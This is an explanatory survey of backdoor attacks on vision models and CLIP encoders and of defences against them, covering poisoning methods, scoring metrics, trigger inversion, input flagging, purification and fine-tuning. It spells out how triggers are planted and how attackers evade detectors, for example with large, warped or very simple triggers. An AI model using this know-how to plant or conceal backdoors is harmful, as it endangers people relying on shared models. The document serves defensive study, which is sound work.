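# Detecting and removing backdoors in trained vision models, and testing removal across models and datasets

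## What a backdoor in an image model is and how defences are scored

A backdoor in an image model is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted and that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model works as users expect on ordinary images, but when an image contains the trigger, it gives an answer the attacker chose, most often one fixed label called the target class. Some researchers call a backdoor a "trojan".

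Research on the subject goes back to *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a street-sign detector to read stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on them. The detector misread 90.3% of the marked stop signs in the test images this way, and also misread a photograph of a real stop sign near their office after they stuck a Post-it on it. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained without the backdoor.

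Attackers can plant backdoors because many people use image models they did not train. These users pay someone else to train the model, or they download a finished one and adapt it. They can check its accuracy on their own pictures, but those pictures lack the trigger, so a backdoored model passes. Their remaining option is to examine or alter the finished model. Methods that do this are called post-training defences, and they are the subject of nearly 60% of the 183 defence papers that Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed in *SoK*. Many of these methods work well in their inventors' own experiments, but it is much less clear whether a removal that succeeds on one model, dataset and trigger also succeeds on others.

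### How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

Gu and colleagues first developed the method on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. For example, the attacker copies a picture of a 1, brightens a few pixels in the bottom right corner (which is dark in every ordinary MNIST picture), labels the copy as a 5 and adds it to the training set. The attacker does the same with many other 1s and leaves the rest of the training set unchanged.

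Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's answers are from the labels, summed over all the pictures, including the doctored copies. The doctored copies have the pen strokes of a 1, and thousands of untouched 1s tie such strokes to the label 1, so the bright corner can account for the label 5 but the strokes cannot. A network that detects the corner and gives it more weight than the strokes fits both sets of pictures. In one variant of the attack, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters devoted to the trigger.

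The finished network classifies a picture of a 1 that was not in the training set as a 1. If someone brightens the corner of the same picture, the network classifies it as a 5. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs of a source digit and a target digit. The attack failed most often on the pair 1-to-5, at 0.09% of the pictures with the brightened corner. Error on clean pictures was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for the network without the backdoor, which classified 99.5% correctly.

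The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker has altered. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests many attacks against many defences, used rates from 0.1% to 10%, and Abad and colleagues found that 1% and 5% are the most common choices. But some attacks work at far lower rates. Carlini and Terzis backdoored a model that learns from captioned web images by poisoning 0.01% of its training data, according to *CleanCLIP* (2023), a paper on a defence for such models.

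A stamped 1 labelled 5 is an example of dirty-label poisoning, and anyone who looks through the training set may notice it. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker puts the trigger only on pictures that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone. This is much harder because a stamped 5 has all the strokes of a 5, so the network can fit its label without using the stamp. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, measured the difference with 25 poisoned pictures in a training set of 50,000. An ordinary patch sent 88.12% of triggered test pictures to the target class when they changed the labels, and 2.60% when they kept the labels correct. The size of the target class also limits a clean-label attacker. In a balanced set with 100 classes, poisoning every picture of the target class gives a poisoning rate of only 1%.

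### The datasets and the networks

Most experiments draw on a small stock of public image collections.

| Dataset | What it holds | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits in grey, 28×28 pixels; 60,000 training images | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour pictures of animals and vehicles, 32×32 pixels; 50,000 training images | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | Pictures of the same kind and number, in finer classes | 100 |
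| GTSRB | German traffic signs; about 39,000 training images | 43 |
| TinyImageNet | A cut-down ImageNet at 64×64 pixels; 100,000 training images | 200 |
| ImageNet-1K | More than a million photographs of objects and animals | 1,000 |
| SUN397 | Photographs of scenes, such as kitchens and harbours | 397 |

The networks come from a few families. VGG is an older design, a plain stack of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. ResNet also uses convolutions but adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it, which makes deep networks easier to train. The number in ResNet-18 or VGG-19 is the number of layers. A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts the image into square patches and computes how each patch relates to the others. In ViT-B/16, B stands for the base model size and 16 is the patch width in pixels.

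CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training on 400 million captioned pictures pulls the embeddings of a picture and its own caption together and pushes mismatched ones apart. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its embedding with those of sentences such as "a photo of a banana" and picks the closest. This lets it sort pictures into classes it wasn't specifically trained on, which is called zero-shot classification. The image network can be a ResNet or a vision transformer.

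### Six attacks that recur in the tests

BadNets, the attack of Gu and colleagues, pastes a small fixed pattern p over part of a picture x. If a mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, the stamped picture is x·(1 − m) + p·m, computed pixel by pixel. Later experiments vary the details. For example, *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues, 2025) puts a random square at a random position.

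Blend overlays a faint trigger on the whole picture. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) mixed each picture x with a key image k, either a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise, as α·k + (1 − α)·x. They kept α small in the training pictures, where a person might notice the overlay, and raised it at test time, when a stronger overlay worked better. In a face-recognition set of about 600,000 pictures, 115 poisoned ones could be enough for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time.

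*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight, smooth distortion as the trigger. The attack draws a random displacement for each point of a coarse grid, interpolates the displacements to the size of the picture and moves the pixels accordingly, using the same distortion every time. People asked to tell distorted pictures from clean ones were wrong on 28% of them, compared with at most 7.7% for four older attacks. The attacker also controls the training, and adds correctly labelled pictures with other random distortions. Without these extra pictures, the network tended to learn pixel-level artefacts of the warping, which made the backdoor easier to find.

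Nguyen and Tran had earlier built an attack, usually known as Input-Aware, that uses a different trigger for each picture. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), they trained a second network, a generator, to produce a pattern for each picture. They penalised patterns that resembled one another and patterns that worked on the wrong picture. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored model assigned 99.32% of pictures with their own trigger to the target class, but still correctly labelled 88.16% of pictures with another picture's trigger. A defender who searches for one pattern that fools the model on every picture may therefore find nothing.

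Narcissus is a clean-label attack that works at very low poisoning rates. Zeng and colleagues used a substitute model to compute a faint pattern that makes pictures of the target class look even more like that class. They added it to some of those pictures and left the labels correct. They poisoned 25 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, a rate of 0.05%, and magnified the pattern at test time. The attack succeeded on 97.36% of test pictures from other classes. The 25 pictures are also 0.5% of the target class. Papers on clean-label attacks quote both kinds of rate, so comparing them requires checking which total each one uses.

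*BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on CLIP that uses a patch as its trigger. Before poisoning any data, the attacker optimises the patch's pixels so that CLIP's embeddings of pictures with the patch are close to those of captions about the target (bananas, in the paper's example) and real photographs of it. Planting the backdoor then takes only a small change in the weights, and later training on clean pictures of bananas conflicts little with the backdoor. An unrelated attack, also called *BadCLIP* (2023), tunes the text prompts that CLIP uses for classification and uses faint added noise as its trigger. Abdelraheem and colleagues tested the patch attack from Liang and colleagues.

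An attacker can carry out BadNets, Blend and Narcissus by slipping images into someone else's training set, but WaNet and Input-Aware, in their original form, require control of the training itself. This difference doesn't matter in practice to a defender who receives only the finished model, since the training is already over and out of reach.

### What the defender has, and four things to attempt with it

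After training, the defender typically has the model's weights and can run, inspect and change the model. Most methods also assume the defender has some clean pictures, sometimes thousands. For defences that retrain the model, Wu and colleagues provided 5% of the training set, or 2,500 labelled pictures on CIFAR-10. Abad and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect clean pictures from the original training set when a model comes from a public repository, and prefer methods that can use similar pictures from elsewhere.

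The defender usually does not know the trigger, the target class, or even whether there is a backdoor. Abdelraheem and colleagues separate two cases. In the trigger-known case, someone has already caught the attack, and the defender has a small set of triggered examples, called the forget set. In the trigger-unknown case, the defender has only clean images. Removing a backdoor is considerably easier with a forget set, so comparing results directly across the two cases is unfair to methods that work without one.

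Defenders attempt four tasks. One is flagging a model, which means deciding whether it has a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, an early method, computes for each class the smallest pattern that would make the model assign every clean picture to that class, and flags the model if one class needs an abnormally small pattern. This kind of search is called trigger inversion. Another task is flagging an input, which means deciding whether a picture that arrives during use carries a trigger. STRIP lays different pictures over the input and checks whether the model's answer changes, as it does for an ordinary picture, or stays the same because a strong trigger keeps forcing it.

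Cleaning an input goes further than flagging it, since the aim is to classify the picture correctly despite the trigger. Repairing a model means changing its weights or removing some of its neurons so that the trigger permanently stops working. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at another. A detector may reliably recognise backdoored models but offer no way to repair them, and some repair methods treat every model the same way without first testing it for a backdoor.

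### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Two figures describe a repair. Write t for the target class, B(x) for picture x with the trigger added, and f for the model.

ASR = (test pictures with true class other than t for which f(B(x)) = t) ÷ (all test pictures with true class other than t)

CA = (clean test pictures for which f(x) is the true class) ÷ (all clean test pictures)

ASR is the attack success rate, and CA is the clean accuracy. An attacker wants both to be high, while a defender wants a low ASR and a CA close to its value before the repair.

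CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test pictures, 1,000 in each of its ten classes. Suppose the target class is "bird". The tester sets aside the 1,000 bird pictures and stamps the trigger on the other 9,000. If the model classifies 8,757 of the stamped pictures as "bird", the attack success rate (ASR) is 8,757 ÷ 9,000, or 97.3%.

Counting the real birds would raise the ASR even for a model with no backdoor. A model that classifies every stamped picture correctly has an ASR of 0% on the 9,000 pictures of other classes. If the tester stamps and counts all 10,000, its ASR is 10%, because it correctly classifies the 1,000 birds as birds. With K classes of equal size, such a model's ASR would be 1/K, which is 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.1% on ImageNet-1K.

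Counting the birds would barely change the score of a working attack, raising the 97.3% to about 97.6%. After a repair, the choice can determine whether the defence appears to have worked, because a remaining ASR of 10% on CIFAR-10 means complete success if the birds are counted but 900 hijacked pictures if they are not. Papers therefore have to say which pictures they count, and their definitions do not always make this clear. Chen and colleagues define the rate as the percentage of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target label, without saying whether this includes inputs that already belonged to that class. Zeng and colleagues state that they use all pictures outside the target class, and a clean CIFAR-10 model scored 0.44% in their test, near the expected zero. Wu and colleagues exclude the target class by implication. They also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered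 pictures that get their original, correct label, and note that ASR and robust accuracy cannot add up to more than 100%. That limit would not hold if the birds were counted, because a perfect model would have an ASR of 10% and a robust accuracy of 100%.

Robust accuracy is useful alongside ASR because a repaired model may stop calling a stamped truck a bird but call it a frog instead. This change lowers ASR even though the label is still wrong.

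Clean accuracy (CA) shows whether a repair has damaged the model's ability to classify ordinary images. A repaired model that answered "cat" to every image would have an ASR of 0% for the target "bird", but its CA on CIFAR-10 would be only 10%. ASR therefore needs to be read alongside CA, though fewer than half of the papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed report CA. Because CA depends heavily on the dataset and the network, the useful measure is how far it drops from the same model's CA before the repair. For example, Wu and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained without a backdoor, reached 93.65% on CIFAR-10 and 57.81% on TinyImageNet, where a vision transformer reached 76.98%.

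Wu and colleagues also fold the two changes into one number, the defence effectiveness rate:

DER = (max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in CA) + 1) ÷ 2

A repair that takes ASR from 97.3% to 2.3% and CA from 94% to 90% has a DER of (0.95 − 0.04 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.955. A repair that changes nothing gets 0.5, so a DER near 0.5 may mean that the repair had no effect. These figures concern only the trigger that the tester tried, and a low ASR for that trigger need not mean that the backdoor is gone, as Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*.

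### ROC-AUC, the score for detectors

A method that flags models or inputs normally produces a suspicion score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it raises the alarm. Each threshold gives a true positive rate (TPR), the share of backdoored items it catches, and a false positive rate (FPR), the share of clean items it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The curve of TPR against FPR over all thresholds is the ROC curve, and the area under it, ROC-AUC, sums up the detector without fixing a threshold:

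ROC-AUC = ∫ TPR d(FPR) = P(score of a random backdoored item > score of a random clean item) + ½ P(the two scores are equal)

Suppose a detector scores 50 backdoored and 50 clean models, which makes 2,500 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model. If the backdoored model has the higher score in 2,250 of those pairs and there are no ties, the ROC-AUC is 2,250/2,500, or 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

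The area under the ROC curve does not depend on how common backdoors are. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but it can make those that monitor a stream of inputs look somewhat better than they are. For example, a detector might have a threshold that catches 95% of triggered pictures and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If 10 pictures in 10,000 carry the trigger, it will catch nine or ten of them and raise about 500 false alarms.

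## Experiments on detecting a backdoored model or a triggered image

Many methods for flagging a backdoored model rely on trigger inversion, and most of these build on Neural Cleanse.

### Neural Cleanse and the unusually small trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) is based on the idea that a trigger is a shortcut. Making a clean classifier label every picture a bird would require changing a large part of each picture, enough to outweigh the truck or cat in it. If the model has a backdoor with "bird" as its target class, adding a patch of a few pixels is enough.

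Neural Cleanse treats each class t in turn as a possible target and searches for a mask m and a pattern Δ. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern covers the original. The search minimises

loss(f(x·(1 − m) + Δ·m), t) + λ·|m|

over a set of clean pictures x. The first term is small when the model f assigns the stamped pictures to class t. In the second term, |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which is the number of covered pixels if every pixel is either fully covered or untouched. The weight λ sets how much a large mask costs, and the program adjusts it during the search so that the pattern sends more than 99% of the clean pictures to t.

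After one search per class, the defender must decide whether the smallest mask is abnormally small. Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. A few extreme values barely affect the MAD.

anomaly index = |mask size − median| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Suppose a ten-class model gives masks of 15, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120 pixels. Their median is 97.5, and the median distance from it, the MAD, is 12.5. The 15-pixel mask has an anomaly index of 82.5 ÷ (1.4826 × 12.5), or about 4.5. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, so it flags this model and identifies the class with the 15-pixel mask as the likely target. The class with the 80-pixel mask is not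 flagged because its index is about 0.9.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They trained four with the BadNets method, using a white square covering roughly 1% of the picture as the trigger. Two of these four recognised faces, from the YouTube Face and PubFig collections. The other two came from the inventors of the Trojan Attack, which designs a trigger to strongly activate a few chosen neurons in a trained network, then retrains the network to connect those neurons to the target class. All six models had an index above 3. The clean versions all stayed below 2, but there were only five of them, because the two Trojan Attack models share an original. A detector that wrongly flags 40% of clean models would still have about an 8% chance of flagging none of the five.

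| Backdoored model | Classes | Planted trigger (pixels) | Mask found (pixels) | Other classes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 16 | 15 | 0 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 23 | 23 |
| PubFig | 65 | 576 | 171 | 0 |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311 | 1 |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574 | 0 |

The patterns that Neural Cleanse found sent more than 97.5% of pictures to the target class. In the four BadNets models, they were in the same place as the planted square and looked roughly like it. In the two Trojan Attack models, they were six to eleven times smaller than the planted trigger and in a different part of the picture. Neural Cleanse therefore finds a pattern that works but may differ from the attacker's trigger, which matters to a defender who wants to use that pattern to remove the backdoor.

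The search is also slow when there are many classes. On the YouTube Face model it took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in all. Wang, Yao and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping early and finishing the search only for the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 random ones.

### Large, warped and image-specific triggers

An attacker can defeat the outlier test by using a larger trigger. In the ten-class example, any mask above about 60 pixels would have an index below 2. On GTSRB, Wang, Yao and colleagues could detect white squares of up to 14×14 pixels, or 19% of the picture. The limit was 18% on MNIST and 39% on YouTube Face. It depends on how much of a picture one must change to turn one ordinary class into another.

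Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, found a much lower limit on trigger size. When they ran Neural Cleanse on VGG-19 models trained on CIFAR-10, it caught every trigger that covered up to 4% of the picture, 40% of those that covered 6%, and none that were larger. The result could also depend on the random starting point. For one model with "airplane" as its target, the search found the planted yellow rectangle in 60% of runs. In the other 40%, it found a shape that resembled a wing, which is a real feature of aeroplanes, and the shape's size did not make it stand out.

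WaNet warps the picture by shifting pixels slightly, so the colour change at any position depends on what the picture shows there. A fixed mask and pattern cannot reproduce that. It also cannot reproduce photo filters, which change the colours of the whole picture in a way that depends on its content. The search can also miss Input-Aware triggers, which differ for each picture.

The attacker can also restrict the backdoor to pictures from one class, or plant several backdoors. If the backdoor is restricted, searching for a pattern that moves all pictures to the target class fails, and the defender has to search every pair of source and target classes. Wang, Yao and colleagues did this successfully on one MNIST model, but it multiplies the work by the number of classes. If there are several backdoors with different target classes, small masks are less unusual. On GTSRB, the outlier test became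 unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes had a trigger, although the masks for those classes were still smaller than all the others.

### ABS: searching from the neurons

Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) starts with the network's neurons. Liu and colleagues reasoned that training on a uniform trigger makes at least one neuron respond to it, and that this neuron can make the network assign almost any picture to the target class. The method needs only one clean picture per class and has four steps.

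1. Run the model on a clean picture, then vary the value of one neuron while holding the rest of its layer fixed, and record how the score of each class changes. In the paper's illustration, a neuron has the value 20 on an ordinary picture. Raising it to 70 lifts the score for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2.
2. Repeat this for all neurons and pictures. Rank each neuron by how much it lifts its favourite class on the least affected picture, minus the same figure for the runner-up class. The subtraction removes neurons that respond to features shared by several classes.
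3. For each of the top ten neurons, search for a pattern that drives the neuron up and leaves the others in its layer nearly unchanged. This is usually impossible for a neuron that detects an ordinary feature, because the same parts of a picture excite several such neurons together.
4. Stamp the pattern on clean pictures that the search did not use. If nearly all of them move to one class, the model probably has a backdoor.

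ABS decides whether a model is backdoored by how well the pattern works rather than how small it is, so large triggers are less of a problem. To handle filters, ABS replaces the mask and pattern with a transformation that computes each new pixel from the old one and the largest, smallest and average values around it.

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, covering seven network designs and six datasets. The triggers included patches, faint perturbations and two Instagram filters. The patterns that ABS found caused the backdoored models to assign between 77% and 100% of the test pictures to one class. The share was mostly far lower for clean models, but the highest was 80%, on CIFAR-10. In some clean CIFAR-10 models, the "trigger" looked like a deer's antlers. Most deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, and the models had learned to rely on antlers so heavily that they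 classified other animals as deer when antlers were stamped on the picture.

ABS appears to be the better detector in the paper's direct comparison with Neural Cleanse, but the size of its lead is uncertain. When Neural Cleanse had the whole training set and the triggers covered about 6% of the picture, it named the right target class in 60% to 78% of the CIFAR-10 and GTSRB models that Liu and colleagues had trained with pixel triggers. With one picture per class, this fell to between 7% and 33%. The same table gives 98% to 100% for ABS, but these figures are averages of how well the inverted triggers worked, not the share of models caught. The table also leaves out false alarms.

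Liu and colleagues also scanned 30 models from a public collection, 15 that estimate age and 15 that identify gender. A small pattern made one age model classify 88% of test pictures as "25–32". The rate was no higher than 57% for any other age model. The researchers called the first model "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty", because the scan could not show whether anyone had planted the pattern.

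The main weakness of ABS is that it assumes a single neuron is enough to reveal the backdoor. Liu and colleagues built three attacks to spread the backdoor over many neurons. ABS still detected all the backdoored models, but only after Liu and colleagues raised the number of candidate neurons from 10 to 40. They acknowledge that a more sophisticated attack could require several neurons to act together, and that searching all combinations would take a lot of computation.

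### Unicorn: searching for the kind of trigger as well

ABS handles filters through one fixed family of transformations. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, made the transformation itself part of the search. They write a triggered picture as

φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·t)

where φ converts a picture into some other representation, φ⁻¹ converts it back, and m and t are a mask and pattern in that representation. For a patch, φ does nothing and the formula reduces to the one in Neural Cleanse. For a warp or a filter, a suitable φ turns a change that varies from picture to picture into a fixed one. Unicorn uses two small neural networks in place of φ and φ⁻¹ and trains them together with m and t.

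With that much freedom, the search could easily find a transformation that fools any model, including a clean one. Unicorn therefore requires that converting a picture and converting it back return nearly the same picture, that the mask be small, and that the stamped picture look similar to the original. Another constraint applies to the activations in a late layer. Unicorn takes a small part of them, 10% by default, from a stamped picture and the rest from unrelated clean pictures. If the search has found the real backdoor, the network should still choose the target class, because the trigger's activations override the others.

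Wang, Mei and colleagues tested Unicorn on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet against eight attacks, including patches, Blend, three photo filters and WaNet, but not Input-Aware. The triggers it found had an average ASR of 95.60%, which shows that the search works on backdoored models but isn't a detection rate. A trigger search can also succeed on a clean model, as the antlers in the ABS experiment showed, so a detection rate would also require knowing how often Unicorn's search does so.

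Trigger inversion has outlasted the size test in Neural Cleanse. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, calls it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's detection rounds, especially as the models grew larger. However, trigger inversion needs far more computation than examining the weights. The report uses the term "natural trojans" for flaws such as the antlers, which a model picks up from ordinary training data and an attacker can exploit without planting anything. Flagging such a model may be useful to a defender who wants to know whether it is safe to use, but it is a false alarm for one who wants to know whether a supplier tampered with it.

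### DECREE: encoders without classes

Neural Cleanse, ABS and Unicorn all need a list of classes to test. CLIP's image encoder has no such list because it outputs an embedding, and the user may not choose any classes until later. A backdoor in such an encoder maps every triggered image to roughly the same embedding, near that of the attacker's target.

*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) introduces DECREE, a detection method that searches for a small patch that makes the embeddings of unrelated pictures nearly identical. The defender doesn't need to know the target, because the search only compares the stamped pictures with one another. The pictures can be a small part of the encoder's training data, less than 10%, or come from a different collection, with which DECREE could still detect backdoored encoders in the paper's experiments.

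Without classes there is also no list of masks in which to look for an outlier, so DECREE uses a fixed threshold. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which tests an attack against DECREE, gives the settings used in its reproduction. The search minimises

s + 10·max(0, 0.99 − c) + 0.001·v

where s is the share of the picture that the patch covers, c is the similarity of the stamped pictures' embeddings (1 if they point in the same direction), and v penalises ragged masks. After 400 steps, the encoder counts as backdoored if s is below 0.10. For a picture of 224×224 pixels, this means a patch smaller than about 71×71 pixels. The rule is simple, but it depends on clean encoders needing a larger patch than that, and a trigger spread over the whole picture gives the search no small patch to find.

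### Weight analysis: learning from known models

Weight analysis examines the suspect model's weights, without searching for a trigger or running the model on any images. The defender collects many models of a similar design, some clean and some with backdoors, and computes features from each one's weights, such as the average and spread of the values in each layer. The defender then trains a classifier to separate the two groups and applies it to the suspect model's features. These features should not depend on the order of the neurons, because swapping two neurons together with all their connections reorders the weights without changing what the network does.

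Checking a model takes little computation once the classifier exists, but the reference models needed to train the classifier can be hard to produce. Training hundreds of them is feasible for CIFAR-10 networks but takes a great deal of computation for something like CLIP. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis works best on smaller models for which a reference set is available, and loses much of its accuracy on large, complex ones, where the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. The classifier also learns from backdoors that the defender planted, and an attacker may use another kind. For some simple types of model, proofs based on cryptographic assumptions show that no efficient test of the weights can reveal a carefully built backdoor.

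Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, also trained a detector on known clean and backdoored models, but used the models' outputs instead of their weights. They optimised a few artificial images together with a classifier that predicts whether a model has a backdoor from its outputs on those images. Checking a new model then requires only running it on the images and classifying its outputs. The area under the ROC curve was close to 1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 0.96 on GTSRB and 0.94 on TinyImageNet. These results are strong but, as with weight analysis, depend on how closely the reference models resemble the suspect one.

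### STRIP and Scale-Up: flagging pictures during use

A defender who cannot examine the model, perhaps because it runs on someone else's server, can still test the pictures sent to it. STRIP, the 2019 method that lays other pictures over the incoming one, measures how much the model's answers vary through their entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ·log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i. If the model is certain that every overlaid copy is a bird, the average entropy is 0. If it spreads its answer evenly over ten classes, the entropy is 3.3 bits. The defender measures the entropy for clean pictures and raises the alarm when an incoming picture falls below nearly all of them.

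This works when the trigger survives the overlay, as a bright patch usually does. A slight warp or faint pattern may not survive, and the model's answers then vary as they would for a clean picture. If the threshold is set below the scores of 99% of clean pictures, the system wrongly rejects one clean picture in a hundred, even if the model never had a backdoor.

Scale-Up, which Guo, Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only the model's labels and no clean pictures to lay over the input. It multiplies all pixel values by several factors, cutting them off at the maximum brightness, and counts how often the label stays the same:

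score = (brightened copies with the original label) ÷ (all brightened copies)

An ordinary picture washes out as it gets brighter and its label tends to change, while a triggered picture more often keeps the target label. When the pixel values are multiplied by five different factors, a picture that keeps its label in all five copies scores 1. The test is weak on pictures that are almost entirely black and white, such as MNIST digits. Black pixels stay black when multiplied and white pixels are already at the maximum, so even a clean digit hardly changes.

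### SemPurify: redrawing the picture

Purification methods clean a picture instead of only flagging it. Early versions shrank or flipped the picture. Later ones, including ZIP (2023), blur the picture, then use a diffusion model (a type of image generator) to restore the lost detail.

Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) found that this restoration often changes the picture's content too, so in *SemPurify* they guide it with a description of the original. They first run a separate tagging model, which must itself be free of backdoors, to produce a list of words such as "church", "tower" and "cloudy" and a more detailed numerical description. They then blur the picture to break up the trigger, and the image generator Stable Diffusion redraws it from the blurred version, the words and the numerical description. In the paper's example, a trigger that makes the attacked classifier call a church a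 dog does not add "dog" to the tags.

The experiments tested ResNet-34 models on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet, with five attacks at a poisoning rate of 5%. The attacks were BadNets, a BadNets variant that resists simple image changes, Blend with noise, Blend with a cartoon, and WaNet. The table shows averages over the five attacks. The last column gives the robust accuracy after purification.

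| Dataset | CA before | CA after | ASR before | ASR after | Triggered pictures labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.4% | 86.3% | 99.9% | 1.2% | 85.0% |
| GTSRB | 98.1% | 90.8% | 99.8% | 2.4% | 85.8% |
| Imagenette | 86.2% | 83.7% | 89.9% | 3.2% | 82.6% |

The share of triggered pictures labelled correctly was higher than with any of the five earlier purification methods compared. This share appears to include pictures that already belonged to the target class, since without a defence it is 10% on CIFAR-10 even when the attack success rate (ASR) is 100%. The ASR seems to exclude those pictures.

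Purification lowers clean accuracy, because the defender doesn't know which pictures carry a trigger and has to purify all of them. The loss varies a good deal. On the GTSRB model with the WaNet backdoor, clean accuracy fell from 98.1% to 81.6%, so nearly one ordinary traffic sign in five got the wrong label. If triggered pictures are rare, these errors could do more harm than the backdoor.

Yu and colleagues also tested SemPurify on CLIP, against the BadCLIP attack that uses faint noise as its trigger. On a set of pet photographs, the ASR fell from 99.3% to 3.2% and clean accuracy from 96.0% to 93.4%. SemPurify takes about half a second per picture on an A100 data-centre graphics processor, compared with 1.0 second for ZIP and 12 to 15 seconds for two other diffusion-based methods. All the attacks in these tests are older than SemPurify, so the results don't show how well it would work against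 a trigger designed to survive the redrawing.

### ODPure: purification for object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it, which gives an attacker more options. A trigger can change the labels, make objects disappear or make the detector report an object that isn't there. Methods such as ODSCAN check the detector itself for a backdoor. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) instead purifies the pictures, using many damaged copies of each one.

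ODPure is based on the observation that damaging an image affects triggers and real objects differently. For example, blur often stopped a chessboard trigger from working, while a change in contrast left it almost fully effective. Every kind of damage made real objects harder to detect, but by more similar amounts. ODPure therefore applies 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, artificial snow and JPEG compression, at three strengths each. A diffusion model restores the resulting 45 copies, and the detector runs on all of them.

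The last step combines the 45 sets of boxes. For each class, ODPure groups boxes that lie close together, measuring the distance between two boxes as

D = (1 − overlap) + distance between centres

where the overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and the distance between centres is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A group needs a core of at least ten nearby boxes. ODPure discards the boxes that belong to no group and keeps the most confident box from each remaining group. A false object that appears in only a few of the copies therefore drops out, while an object that the trigger had hidden can return if it reappears in enough of them.

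Zeng, Duan and colleagues tested ODPure on two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and two datasets, COCO and PASCAL VOC. With a chessboard trigger, ODPure reduced the ASR to 0% in all four cases where the attack added false objects. The ASR was still 1.5% to 17.4% where the attack changed labels, and 18.9% to 28.0% where it hid objects. Detection quality mostly stayed within a few points of the clean detector's. ZIP, which was designed for classifiers, reduced the ASR of one label-changing attack to 2.8%, but detection quality was only 30.6%, compared with 52.0% after ODPure.

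They also tested triggers chosen with the defence in mind. After purification, a Poké Ball sticker, which the diffusion model might restore as a real object, had an ASR of 6.7% to 46.0%. A plain white square was more effective, with an ASR of 24.4% to 72.6%, because it has little fine detail for the damage to destroy. The paper's main text reports a reduction of over 60% for this trigger, but the largest reduction in its detailed results is about 56%, from 86.6% to 38.5%. An attacker who knows about ODPure can therefore keep much of the backdoor's effect by using a very simple trigger.

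ODPure takes about 15 seconds per picture on an RTX 3090 graphics card, and nearly all of that time goes to restoration. A camera recording 30 pictures a second would produce 450 in that time. Zeng, Duan and colleagues suggest using the current version for offline safety checks and cleaning datasets, and expect that faster diffusion models could eventually make it practical in vehicles.

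## Experiments on removing a backdoor with clean images only

Purification has to run on every picture for as long as the model is in use. Repairing the model takes more work at the start, but afterwards the model runs at its normal speed. The repairs below need only clean pictures with correct labels or captions. They differ mainly in where they look for the backdoor, although the simplest one doesn't look for it.

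### Plain fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the model's training on clean images, usually with a low learning rate, so the weights change only a little at each step. The defender hopes the network will stop responding to the trigger, because networks often lose abilities that later training does not use.

However, training on clean images may leave the backdoor unchanged. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) point out in *Fine-Pruning* that the neurons that respond to a trigger are often dormant on clean images, meaning they output zero. A dormant neuron has no effect on the loss, so training does not change its weights. In their experiments, fine-tuning cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 0% on a face-recognition network, but only from 99.1% to 92.1% on a traffic-sign detector.

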